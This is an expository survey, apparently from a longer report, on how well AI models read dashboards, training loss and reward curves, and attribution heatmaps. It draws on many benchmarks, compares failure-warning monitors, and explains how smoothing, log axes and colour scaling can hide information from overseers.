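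For one question, the agent has to find the year between 2008 and 2014 in which China's cotton consumption was lowest. The dashboard opens on cotton production, so the agent has to choose "Domestic Consumption" from a menu before reading the line. If it skipped the menu, it could read the production line perfectly and still give the wrong year.

Each agent worked in a web browser on a virtual computer. At each step, it received a screenshot and chose a mouse or keyboard action, with a limit of 25 steps. In a second version of the test, it also received the accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons, menus and other elements on the screen. Grading followed ChartQAPro's rules, including the 5% tolerance for most numbers. The table shows the percentage scores of five agents.

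| Agent | Screenshots only | Screenshots and accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.86 | 38.69 |
| Jedi-7B with GPT-4o | 33.09 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 11.50 | 22.94 |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 22.69 | 18.50 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.03 | 15.28 |

The best score, 38.69%, depended on the accessibility tree. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored less than a third of that from screenshots alone. The best agent without the tree used GPT-4o to plan the steps and Jedi-7B, a small model trained to find things on a screen, to locate the controls. Locating controls was evidently a large part of the difficulty. Questions that spanned several dashboards were the hardest, and Gemini scored only 15.22% on them even with the tree.

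Kartha and colleagues counted the tasks in which Gemini made each kind of error. It misused navigation controls in 66 tasks, 40 of them involving dropdown menus. It made errors with the charts themselves in 43 tasks and planning errors in 25. They did not count reasoning errors separately, but 20 sampled cases included misread lines and a year that an agent had misremembered from an earlier step.

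These counts cover only some of the failures. Gemini's score implies that it failed roughly 179 of the 292 tasks, but its three counts add up to 134. Jedi-7B with GPT-4o failed roughly 195 tasks, but its counts add up to only 58. Kartha and colleagues describe this pair as less prone to every type of error, which is hard to reconcile with its lower overall score.

Agents often repeated steps they had already completed. In one case, an agent had all the information it needed by step 9 but kept going until it reached the 25-step limit. Gemini hit that limit in 77 cases, and doubling it on 50 sampled tasks left its accuracy unchanged at 35.33%. Some agents also took a screenshot before the dashboard had finished updating, so they mistook the old data for the newly filtered data.

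The researchers posted the first version, *DashboardQA* (2025), in August 2025, and newer models have since replaced the main ones it tested.

### Newer agents

Agents from 2026 do better but still often fail when given only screenshots. *DashAct* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 348 questions about 142 real dashboards, which average 9.5 views each. Gemini 3 Flash Preview answered 51.7% correctly, Claude Sonnet 5 47.7% and GPT-5 14.1%. The questions differ from DashboardQA's and needed fewer key actions on average, so comparing the two sets of scores gives only a rough measure of progress. *DashAct* didn't include the strongest recent models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon.

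GPT-5's low score probably reflects poor clicking more than poor reading. When the researchers gave it the correct history and asked for the next action, it pointed to the right view 61.8% of the time, but hit the right item in only 13.1% of those cases. All nine main models found controls, such as buttons and menus, more easily than marks on a chart. On full screenshots, Claude Sonnet 5 located 94.4% of controls but only 53.4% of marks. Difficulty locating marks matters because many dashboards show an exact value only when the user points at a mark.

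Some agents lost track of the dashboard's state. They would make a selection, miss the change on the screen, and click again, which undid the selection. Another agent, OpAgent-32B, searched the visible screen for a filter instead of first opening the filter panel. It could find the button that opened the panel when the researchers told it to look for it.

A model can get better at operating a dashboard without getting much better at answering questions about it. Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to operate dashboards and tested it on 35 tasks. The share of key actions it completed rose from 14.0% to 51.2%, but its accuracy rose only from 5.7% to 8.6%, or from two correct answers to three. Agents sometimes completed every key action and still gave a wrong answer, especially when they had to combine values from different states of the dashboard.

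### Giving the model the dashboard's settings

Software can supply the current filters and selections as text, so the model doesn't have to infer them from the screen. *WidgetVA* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this and lets a model filter or zoom by command instead of by mouse. The paper compares several levels of support on 516 tasks with one view and 608 with two to six linked views. The table gives GPT-5.6 Luna's average answer scores out of 100.

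| What the model received | One view | Linked views |
|---|---|---|
| The initial view only | 45.0 | 47.0 |
| Tools for filtering, zooming and so on | 61.4 | 51.0 |
| The same tools, organised by view, with the current settings | 67.7 | 58.1 |
| All of this and written procedures for common analyses | 72.6 | 60.7 |
| People | 74.8 | 57.1 |

On linked views, tools alone raised the model's score by four points, and organising those tools and describing the settings added another seven. Chen, Tang and colleagues think models need to see how an action in one view changes the others. The model's small lead over people on linked views is weak evidence, because only two people took part and they did a tenth of the tasks.

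Even with this support, a model can answer from the wrong data. In several tasks, models had to select a region of a chart covering certain prices and revenues. They filtered by category instead, then answered from data that included points outside the region. In another task, GPT-5.6 Luna applied the right filter, sorted the bars and compared the right groups, but answered "West" when the correct answer was "East".

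Scores were much lower on open-ended questions. On linked views, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 88.8 when the question specified what to find and how to find it, but 35.3 when the model had to explore the dashboard and choose something worth reporting. People scored 76.9 and 33.9 on the same two types of question. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which compared open-ended answers with a list of expected findings and could mark down a valid observation that wasn't on the list. An overseer who asks an open-ended question such as "Does anything look wrong?" would be wise to add specific ones about the measures that matter most.

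*Agentic Dashboards* (2026) describes a design in which each view records the data it covers, the method, the assumptions and any checks. With an ordinary dashboard, an overseer can ask the model to give the panel title, filters and time range beside every number it reports. If any of these isn't visible, the model should mark it as unknown.

### o11y-bench

An agent can also query the data behind a dashboard instead of reading the screen. Grafana Labs' *Introducing o11y-bench* (2026) describes a test of this approach released that April. Its 63 tasks include querying measurements and logs, investigating incidents, and editing or repairing dashboards. Grafana Labs ran 29 model variants three times on each task, 5,481 attempts in all, using a working copy of Grafana filled with artificial data.

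For many query tasks, the grader runs its own reference query on the same data and compares the result with the number in the agent's answer. For example, it can check an agent's claim that 95% of requests finished within 2.3 seconds. For dashboard edits, the grader inspects the saved dashboard and, where necessary, runs the saved panel's query.

More reasoning did not always help. In one task, agents had to identify which service had the largest backlog of retries over about six hours, how large it got, and whether the next-worst service had a comparable problem. Some agents that reasoned at length gathered too much information and ran out of time. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first overall with reasoning turned off and second with it set to high.

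Editing dashboards was the hardest category. An agent has to write the right query, connect it to the dashboard's menus and save the result so that it still works when someone changes a setting. Grafana Labs notes that such edits are easy to get almost right. A small mistake can mislead everyone who uses the dashboard, because a panel connected to the wrong service can still show plausible numbers.

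Grafana Labs defines the main score, Pass^3, as the average score across three runs. It also writes that a perfect Pass^3 means getting a task right all three times, but a lower average doesn't show how often that happened. A model that succeeded in two of three runs on every task would average 67%, but would score zero under the usual, stricter definition, which counts a task only if all three runs succeed. An overseer who needs consistent answers therefore needs to see the individual runs.

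Grafana Labs also has a commercial interest in the subject, and it announced the test alongside its own new AI monitoring products. But it has published the tasks, grading code and results, so other teams can check them and run the test themselves.

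## Reading training curves

Engineers usually view training curves in tools such as Weights & Biases and TensorBoard, which plot loss, accuracy and other measures, as *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains. They decide whether to continue or stop a run based on a few recognisable shapes in the curves, but the plot's settings can hide most of these shapes from both people and models.

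### Signs of trouble

A training run diverges when its loss keeps climbing. A spike is a sharp jump in loss that usually comes back down. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on training an open language model, counts a loss value as a spike if it exceeds the median over roughly the last 1% of the run by more than five times the typical recent variation. The developers let training continue through one narrow spike but returned to an earlier checkpoint after a cluster of wide ones. An overseer therefore needs to know how long a spike lasted as well as how high it went.

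A plateau in a training curve can mean the model has stopped learning. Early in a run, it can also mean the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is still warming up from a low value. Overfitting appears when the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss rises, so an overseer needs both curves to detect it.

Sometimes the reward rises while answer quality falls, because the reward only approximates what the developers want. Readers cannot detect this from the reward curve alone. In LLMZero's chemistry run, the KL loss grew 16-fold and the average answer lengthened from 1,630 to 2,278 tokens, with no gain in the validation score. Fang and colleagues report that the KL loss jumped one or two training phases before the validation score fell.

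Some alarming shapes in a loss curve are harmless. *LIFE-VLR* (2026) describes a 5,000-update run in which the researchers withheld the image from part of the model after update 1,000, and the loss jumped. The loss then fell, but jumped again after update 3,000, when they restored the image and replaced the question with a generic instruction. A model given only the plot could reasonably call either jump a failure, so an overseer should list planned changes in the prompt.

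### How a plot can hide them

Smoothing replaces each value with a running average, which makes the trend easier to see. One common version keeps 99% of the previous average and adds 1% of the new value:

s_t = 0.99 × s_(t−1) + 0.01 × y_t

Here y_t is the loss at step t and s_t is the smoothed value. Suppose the loss is steady at 2, jumps to 7 for one step and returns to 2. The smoothed line rises by 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, then takes 69 steps to fall halfway back. On a vertical axis from 0 to 10 over 400 pixels, the raw spike is 200 pixels tall and the smoothed one is 2. The table shows the effect of smoothing on other jumps.

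| Jump in the raw loss | Duration in steps | Peak rise in the smoothed line |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 100 | 3.17 |

The top two rows would look almost identical on a smoothed plot, although one spike is narrow and tall and the other is wide and low. Smoothing also delays signs of divergence. If the loss climbs steadily, the smoothed line ends up 99 steps behind it.

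A logarithmic vertical axis shrinks spikes too. The jump from 2 to 7 takes up half the height of a linear axis from 0 to 10 but only 18% of a logarithmic axis from 0.01 to 10. A logarithmic horizontal axis squeezes the end of the run. If it covers steps 1 to 100,000, the second half of training takes up only 6% of the width, so a late plateau or a late rise in validation loss can be hard to see.

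When a plot overlays several runs, the lines drawn last cover the others. Noise makes this worse, because two runs whose average losses differ by 0.03 can overlap almost completely if each value varies by 0.1.

Clipping the vertical axis can cut off the top of a spike, but without clipping, a few high values can flatten the rest of the curve. If the axis has to include a starting loss of 10, changes near 2 look tiny. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* handles this well in two of its plots by fitting the vertical axis to the data after the first 2% of the run and noting how many earlier points are above the range.

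A training curve can leave out some values. K2-V2's published loss curve omits the stretches of training that the developers discarded by restarting from an earlier checkpoint, although the spikes in those stretches are counted in a chart beside it. Tracking tools may also return only a sample of a long log. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, the researchers requested the log of one 29,329-step run and received 3,000 records. If those records were evenly spaced, a spike lasting one step had about a 90% chance of being left out.

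Software can catch many of these events before anyone plots them. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes a monitor that compares each loss with a moving average and flags large deviations, doublings, and infinite or undefined values. The monitor also identifies the data batch with the highest loss at each flagged step, though according to the paper, such records alone do not establish the cause of a spike. An overseer could give a model the list of flagged steps along with the plot.

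### Forecasting real runs

A model could see every feature of a curve without understanding what those features mean for the run. Xinran Zhao and colleagues tested that understanding in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (November 2026). Their benchmark, Tea Leaves, has 682 real training runs: 150 each from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 232 that members of the public shared on Hugging Face. A forecaster receives the first 20% of a run, along with its settings, a description and parts of the training code, and predicts the curve at eight later points from 30% to 100% of the planned length.

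The models received numbers instead of images. For pretraining and fine-tuning runs, these were ten averages, each covering 2% of the planned run. The scores therefore measure how well models understand training, not how well they read plots. They also measure forecasting, and a model could describe the first 20% of a curve perfectly but still forecast the rest badly.

Zhao and colleagues compare each forecast with the simplest alternative, which is to repeat the last observed value. For a run r, the error ratio is

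ρ(r) = average error of the forecast / average error of repeating the last value

Both averages cover the same eight points. The researchers take the geometric mean of ρ over the runs in each group (one kind of training from one source), then the geometric mean over the groups. Calling the result R, the skill score is

S = 1 − R

A perfect forecast scores 1 and repeating the last value scores 0. A worse forecast than that scores below 0.

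In the study's example, a forecaster has an error of 0.05 on one run and 0.30 on another, while repeating the last value gives an error of 0.20 on both. The ratios of the forecaster's error to this baseline are 0.25 and 1.5. Their geometric mean is √(0.25 × 1.5) = 0.61, so the skill score is 1 − 0.61 = 0.39. With an ordinary average of the ratios, the score would be 0.125. With the geometric mean, halving the error on one run and doubling it on another cancel out.

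The table gives scores for two of the strongest of the 11 language models in the main comparison. LC-PFN, the best curve fitter, is a small network that was trained on artificial learning curves and takes only the curve as input.

| Forecaster | Loss curves | Reward curves | Publicly shared runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| LC-PFN | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
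| Repeating the last value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On smooth loss curves, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over the curve fitter LC-PFN is small enough to be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 scored higher, at 0.71, when it saw the curve without the settings, description or code, and its lead over LC-PFN is statistically significant. Its lead is also significant on reward curves, where noise makes it hard to improve on a forecast that repeats the last value.

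Gemini 3.1 Pro forecast loss curves well, with a score of 0.61, but scored −0.15 on reward curves. That is worse than repeating the last value, because the model expected rewards to keep improving. In 49% of its reward forecasts, the predicted path went outside the range of values the run ever reached, compared with 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An overseer who asks such a model whether a stalled run will recover may get an overly optimistic answer.

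Settings and code helped most when the start of the curve was misleading. They cut Claude Opus 5's error by 36% on pretraining runs where the learning rate was still warming up for at least half of the visible part of the curve, but raised it by 32% on the other pretraining runs.

### Explaining a curve

Overseers also ask why a curve looks as it does. Zhao and colleagues tested a simple version of this question by showing models two curves and two sets of settings and asking which settings produced which curve. Guessing would score 50%. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol were right about 85% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was right exactly 50% of the time.

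With four options instead of two, every model's score fell towards chance. The best score was 33.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers suggest that models can compare two candidates but can't evaluate one on its own. An odd training curve usually has more than two possible causes, so a model's explanation deserves less trust than its 85% score on pairs suggests.

The strongest models did better when they knew about a specific change. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small runs, some with a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of training. After reading a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs where only one run had the change. Picking whichever run was ahead at the 20% mark was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the final loss by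 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116. This pilot tested only one kind of code change, but its results are a good reason to include recent changes in the prompt.

### Warning of failures

No method reliably flagged failing runs in advance. Zhao and colleagues collected 100 runs that failed through a collapsing reward, runaway KL divergence, a loss jump that never recovered, or an infinite or undefined value. They matched each with two healthy runs. When the visible part of the log stopped short of the failure by 2% of the planned run length, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each rated a failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time. When the gap was 10%, this fell to 61% for Claude and 67% for GPT.

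In another test, closer to live monitoring, each monitor checked a run up to four times and could raise one alarm. The researchers set its threshold to allow a false alarm on about one in five healthy runs. The last column shows when the typical correct alarm came, as a percentage of the planned run.

| Monitor | Failures caught (%) | Median warning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees using curve statistics | 41 | 60 |
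| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36 | 9 |
| Gradient-size rule | 30 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 6 |
| Loss-spike rule | 17 | 8 |

A threshold on KL divergence caught 51%, but the comparison is unfair because a similar threshold defined 38 of the 100 failures.

False alarms would be a serious problem because most runs are healthy. If 10 runs in 100 failed, GPT-5.6 Sol would at these rates flag about 4 of the 10 failing runs and 18 of the 90 healthy ones, so fewer than one in five flagged runs would be failing. The lack of a flag would also be weak evidence that a run is healthy, because the model would miss about 6 of the 10 failures.

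Zhao and colleagues think the loss and reward logs themselves may contain too little warning of problems. An engineer who suspects trouble can also inspect the data and the outputs and gradients of the model being trained, and they suggest giving AI models the same access.

### Log density, related runs and tools

All methods lost much of their skill on the publicly shared runs, which had a median of 7 logged points in each 2% stretch, compared with 59 in the curated runs. To check whether the logs caused this drop, Zhao and colleagues thinned the curated logs to the same density, added similar noise, and fitted the best smooth curve they could using the whole run. Thinning and noise together reproduced 95% of the difference in error between the two sets, and thinning alone reproduced about 40%.

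Sparse logging permanently loses measurements, but averaging a dense log may do little harm to a forecast. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the trend about as well from averages over 2% of a run as from averages over 0.2%. A team looking for short spikes still needs the individual steps.

Examples from similar runs helped much more. GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves fell by 39% when its prompt included the complete curves of the three runs with the most similar settings, chosen from a database of 1,726 past runs. Three random runs cut the error by only 3%, which could be due to chance, so the benefit came from the similarity. A team that keeps its old logs could do the same when asking a model about a new run.

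Tools made little difference. Zhao and colleagues ran two models as agents for up to 20 turns in a sandbox with the files and Python. Claude Opus 5 gained 0.09 on fine-tuning runs and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 0.06. Letting Claude also search the literature and public code raised its gain to 0.11. The agents cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer. Tools raise scores on chart images because they help a model find values, but here the models already had the values.

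### Pictures of training curves

No published benchmark appears to check models' readings of loss curve images against the logs. LLMZero comes closest, because its Claude models received plots of live and finished runs.

Fang and colleagues removed the plots on the music theory task and kept the text summaries. Final accuracy was 82.4% without plots and 82.2% with them. But without plots, the search used computing time only 0.6 times as efficiently, because the component that stops weak runs had relied on them. They ran each version only once, so the experiment can't detect small effects on accuracy.

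People also checked the system's diagnoses against the logged measures for 13 changes of settings along the best path for each of the four tasks, and found every observation correct. That is encouraging, but the system may have taken the numbers from the text summaries instead of the curves. The check also covered only paths that the search had selected for their good results, and diagnoses on abandoned paths may have been worse. Fang and colleagues document models confusing two measures with similar names, a mistake about labels that a sharper image would not fix.

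In a smaller version of the experiment, the final test score depended heavily on which model guided training. It was 61.5% with Claude Opus 4.8, 55.5% with Sonnet 4.6 and 39.5% with Haiku 4.5. Training with no intervention reached 44.0%, so Haiku 4.5's advice made the result worse. When Opus 4.8 saw only the reward, without KL, entropy or the other measures, the score fell to 49.5%.

Other systems that adjust live runs, including *AI Training Manager*, don't use images. In *Interactive Training* (2025), o4-mini received a text summary of recent losses at every step and chose whether to double, halve or keep the learning rate. The researchers had deliberately set the rate too high, and the model lowered it in time for the run to recover.

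### Research agents that inspect their own plots

AI research agents often plot their own results, and some use a multimodal model to look at the plots. *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities* (Gandhi, Bolliet and Zubeldia, 2025) describes two versions of the AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers. The original chose its next experiments from text alone. Its successor used a multimodal model to make plots clearer and to flag bugs.

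In Gandhi and colleagues' system, GPT-4o writes a checklist of what a correct plot should look like, and a multimodal model then checks the plot against it without seeing the code. One task was to plot how the temperature of the cosmic microwave background varies with angular scale. The checklist put the first peak near 220 on the horizontal axis. The multimodal model flagged that the agent's plot put the peak near 900 and that the curve was orders of magnitude too high. Another agent traced both errors to a line of code that applied a scaling factor twice.

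On ten tasks where the goal was to find a better model for a dataset, this system succeeded on the first attempt 70% to 80% of the time. Versions with code and text succeeded 40% to 50% of the time, and versions with code alone 20% to 30%. Ten tasks are too few for precise estimates, and the researchers created the datasets themselves.

The checklist may explain much of the success. Physics predicts where the peak should be, so a large error is easy to recognise. There is no exact prediction for a new training run, but an overseer could supply a rough one, such as the range of losses that similar runs reached by the same step.

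*BiomechAgent* (2026) reports a smaller gain from letting an agent see its own plots, which show human movement. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 66% on tasks that required interpreting the plots and 44% with vision turned off. Without vision, it still solved many of the tasks by writing code to find peaks or compute statistics. In *Beyond Pixels* (2026), agents that develop machine learning models can draw plots while they work and then use tools to retrieve the exact values for comparisons.

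Research agents also produce progress curves, which show the best score so far on a task. These curves rise in steps with long flat stretches between them. Zhao and colleagues found that models could not forecast a single agent's curve more accurately than a baseline that repeats its last value, because the models predicted gains that never came. But when given the early curves of every agent on a task, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the tasks fairly well by how much improvement was still to come, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

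### What line charts suggest

Without a direct test, the best evidence comes from other line charts. Strong models can probably tell whether a single, clearly labelled curve is rising or falling, and which of two well-separated lines is lower. They are less likely to read exact values correctly. On PlotGround's biology figures, even the best model was often more than 2% off. Final losses often differ by less than that between runs, so an error such as reading 2.04 as 2.10 could be larger than the difference being measured.

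Short spikes are a greater concern, because the models that extracted data from line charts tended to smooth over sudden jumps. If the plotted curve is itself smoothed, a spike can be lost either in the plotting or in the model's reading. Training curves also combine several features that each cause trouble on their own, including logarithmic axes, overlapping lines and a familiar overall shape that a model can describe without reading the plot closely.

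Researchers could measure these effects with the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues have released. They could draw each run with and without smoothing, on linear and logarithmic axes, and with and without clipping, then ask a model to list the spikes and plateaus. K2-V2's rule would identify the true spikes wherever the log is dense enough. They could also ask the same questions with the numbers instead of the image, to see how many errors come from misreading the plot and how many from misunderstanding the run.

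## Reading attribution heatmaps

An attribution heatmap plots estimates, whereas a training curve plots values that software logged during the run. Two attribution methods can give different estimates for the same answer from the same model.

### From scores to colours

To make a heatmap, an attribution method first scores each pixel, patch or word of the input. Some methods use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if one part of the input changed slightly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write the simplest version as ∂S/∂x, where S is the model's output for one class, such as "bird", and x is the input.

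Suppose a toy model computes S = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂, with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 10. The gradients are 2 and 0.5, so a gradient map marks x₁ as more important. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0 and 5, so a map of those products marks only x₂. Both maps are correct, but the gradient map shows which input the output is most sensitive to, while the product map shows which input produced this output of 5.

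Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline x̄, such as a black image, to the real input:

IG = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

The averaging helps when the output has levelled off. If a model already assigns 99.9% probability to "bird", a slight change to the beak barely changes the output, so the plain gradient there is close to zero. Grad-CAM takes gradients at a late layer of the network, which gives coarser maps. Researchers also plot attention weights, which record how much weight the model gave each patch.

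Other methods hide parts of the input. If covering a patch lowers the probability of the model's answer from 0.90 to 0.60, the patch scores 0.30. These methods need no access to the model's internals, but covering each patch of a 16 × 16 grid in turn takes 256 extra runs per image. Whatever the method, software then rescales the scores, gives each one a colour and usually lays the result over the original image.

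Suppose a model reports an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray, the heatmap is red over the heart, and an AI summary concludes that the model based its diagnosis on the right evidence. That conclusion is justified only if the attribution scores reflect what the model used, the heatmap reflects those scores, the summary describes the heatmap correctly, and the conclusion follows from that description.

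### Do the scores reflect what the model used?

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed that some popular methods produced much the same map regardless of what the model had learned. They replaced a trained model's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output, which should change any map that explains what the model learned. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, did not.

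"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tested models trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of each object, and its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. A map that outlines a bird may therefore show only where the bird's edges are. Passing these tests shows that a map depends on the model's weights, but not that it identifies the right regions.

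Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, covered each patch of a chest X-ray in turn and measured how much the model's answer changed. They then compared those changes with the model's attention map. For three versions of the medical model MedGemma-4B, the correlation ranged from −0.05 to −0.17, so patches that received more attention mattered slightly less, if anything. On a second set of X-rays, the correlation was about +0.06. Attention was probably almost no help in identifying which patches mattered.

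Part of that mismatch could come from covering one patch at a time. As *AnswerMap* (2026) points out, a patch gets a score of zero if the rest of the image makes up for hiding it. An enlarged heart spans many patches, so hiding one may not change the answer even when the model relies on the heart.

The comparison with ordinary X-ray classifiers is also less clear than Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest. They report that two classifiers passed their tests, while no multimodal model had more than 22% of its map inside the area radiologists marked. But one of those classifiers had only 20.9% of its map there.

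Attention maps can be faithful in some models. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a model with a component for finding relevant regions. Hiding the regions it attended to cut accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while hiding the same number of randomly chosen regions cut it only to 77.7%. An overseer therefore needs a test of the particular model and attribution method in use.

AnswerMap builds its maps from the model's own answers. It cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether the strip contains the thing in question. Each cell's score is the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability for its column. This takes 16 questions, whereas hiding the cells one by one takes 65 runs. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-4B's correct answers changed after the researchers deleted the highest-scoring eighth of the image.

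| How the map was made | Questions about text in photos (%) | Questions about scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Hiding one cell at a time | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Gradients combined with attention | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Random region | 8.2 | 4.5 |

On scene questions, deleting the region with the most attention hurt performance no more than deleting a random one. Even deleting the region AnswerMap highlighted left 78% of the correct answers unchanged, so the highlighted area was usually not essential.

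AnswerMap can also highlight empty areas. If an object appears in the top left and bottom right corners, both rows and both columns get a "yes", so the map highlights the other two corners too. A model may also recognise something in a single strip that it did not use when it saw the whole image.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, search for a small set of regions that together support an answer. Insertion tests check whether the model still gives that answer when shown only those regions, and deletion tests check whether it stops giving it when they are removed. On a test of whether models report objects that are absent from an image, a single mask corrected 94% of the selected cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 96% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. Search methods have an advantage on insertion tests, though, because they optimise much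 the same quantity the tests measure.

*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that researchers use "Grad-CAM" for several different calculations. Some average the gradients into a weight for each channel of the network, while others apply the gradients directly to attention values. Two similar heatmaps with the same label may therefore show different things, so an overseer should ask which calculation produced each one.

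### Does the picture reflect the scores?

Suppose that hiding the most important patch of one image lowers the probability of the model's answer from 0.95 to 0.05. In another image, hiding the most important patch lowers it from 0.950 to 0.941. The peak scores are 0.9 and 0.009. Plotting software often stretches each map to its own maximum:

displayed value = score / highest score in that map

| Patch | Image A, score | Image A, displayed | Image B, score | Image B, displayed |
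|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.009 | 1.0 |
| Middle | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.0045 | 0.5 |
| Lowest | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.1 |

The two heatmaps look the same, although the model relied heavily on one patch of image A and on no single patch of image B. Neither a person nor an AI could tell them apart without the original numbers.

A model that hardly uses its images can produce such a map. LLaVA-RAD, another model that Sadanandan and Behzadan tested, gave the same answer with and without the X-ray 99.1% of the time. Its heatmap would still have a bright red region after stretching.

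A low peak can be a warning, and AnswerMap uses it to detect objects that the model claims to see but that aren't there. A row and a column with "yes" probabilities of 0.95 give a cell a score of about 0.9, while probabilities of 0.095 give about 0.009. Stretching each map to its own maximum would erase this difference. Drawing every map on the same fixed scale or printing the peak score beside each map would preserve it. If the raw scores are available, the overseer can also give those to the model.

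Dropping the signs of the scores also loses information, because evidence against an answer then looks the same as evidence for it. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a model's upper layers, its integrated-gradients map without signs still looked like the bird in the photo, but the signed map's correlation with the original fell to about zero almost immediately.

Laying a semi-transparent heatmap over an image changes the heatmap's colours. Pure red at half opacity looks pink over white and dark red over black, so the same score appears in two colours, neither of which matches the colour bar. This can happen within a single X-ray, which has both light and dark areas. Placing the heatmap beside the image avoids the problem.

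### Does the model read the colours correctly?

Thermal images offer indirect evidence, because each colour stands for a temperature and a colour bar gives the scale. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on them. Most of the newer ones read the numbers at the ends of the colour bar perfectly, although InternVL3 8B often misplaced the decimal point, reading 33.5 as 335. Matching a colour to a value was harder. The table gives the average error at a marked point and the percentage of correct answers when models compared the same body part on two people.

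| Reader | Error at a marked point (°C) | Comparing two people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.73 | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.86 | 74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.04 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.26 | 57 |
| InternVL3 38B | 3.63 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 8B | 2.88 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 8B, after training | 1.55 | 58 |

InternVL3 38B read the ends of the colour bar without error but was still off by 3.63 °C at marked points, so misreading the printed numbers did not cause this error. Gemini 3 Pro beat people on single points but not on comparisons, which are closer to what an overseer needs from a heatmap. The small errors may overstate the models' ability, since body temperatures vary little and a typical value is a good guess; some models answered 37 °C regardless of the image.

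The wording of the question can matter as much as the image. Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, asked Qwen3-VL-4B to choose which of nine locations held a named object. It was right 68.5% of the time when the options were in English and 20.0% when they were pixel coordinates, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Gemini's accuracy fell by 11.1 points with coordinates, while GPT-4o showed no such drop. Five models also each named the colours on the same colour wheel differently, so a region that one model calls "orange" may be "red" to another. An overseer can ask the model to describe the location in words and read the value from the colour bar.

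Wang, Shao and colleagues found that models often treated the darkest cells in a heatmap as important without checking whether they were central to the findings. Their ChartFI test covered chart descriptions, and heatmaps were its most common chart type. Viridis, a common colour scheme, uses dark purple for the lowest values, so a model with this habit would pick out the region that contributed least on an attribution map in those colours.

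### The one direct test

There is little direct evidence on how well multimodal models read attribution heatmaps. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test, reported in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*. They made Grad-CAM maps for 200 images and asked two models from 2024 to explain whether the highlighted area supported the classifier's label, and to score the match from zero to five.

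They showed the maps in two ways. One was the usual coloured overlay. The other kept the original colours but blacked out areas with low scores, multiplying each pixel by

M = 1/(1 + exp(α(β − v)))

Here v is the pixel's score scaled to between 0 and 1, β is the cutoff, and α sets its sharpness. With α = 25 and β = 0.4, a pixel scoring 0.5 keeps 92% of its brightness and one scoring 0.3 keeps 8%. The researchers then judged whether each written explanation was acceptable and compared the models' scores with their own.

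| Model | Acceptable text, overlay (%) | Acceptable text, masked (%) | Correlation with people, overlay | Correlation with people, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 54 | 79 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76 | 86 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The human raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.71 with each other. Masking probably helped because the overlay hides the object that the model has to recognise. But masking also discards information, since pixels scoring 0.6 and 1.0 look almost equally bright.

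Even unreliable readings may be useful when combined over many images. Nguyen and colleagues trained 31 classifiers to tell cats from dogs, some on data where every cat picture had a red dot in the corner. For each classifier, they counted the images, out of 20, that it got wrong or for which the multimodal model gave it a low score. The absolute correlation between this count and whether the training data contained the dot was 0.70. An overseer could use such counts to choose which classifiers to inspect.

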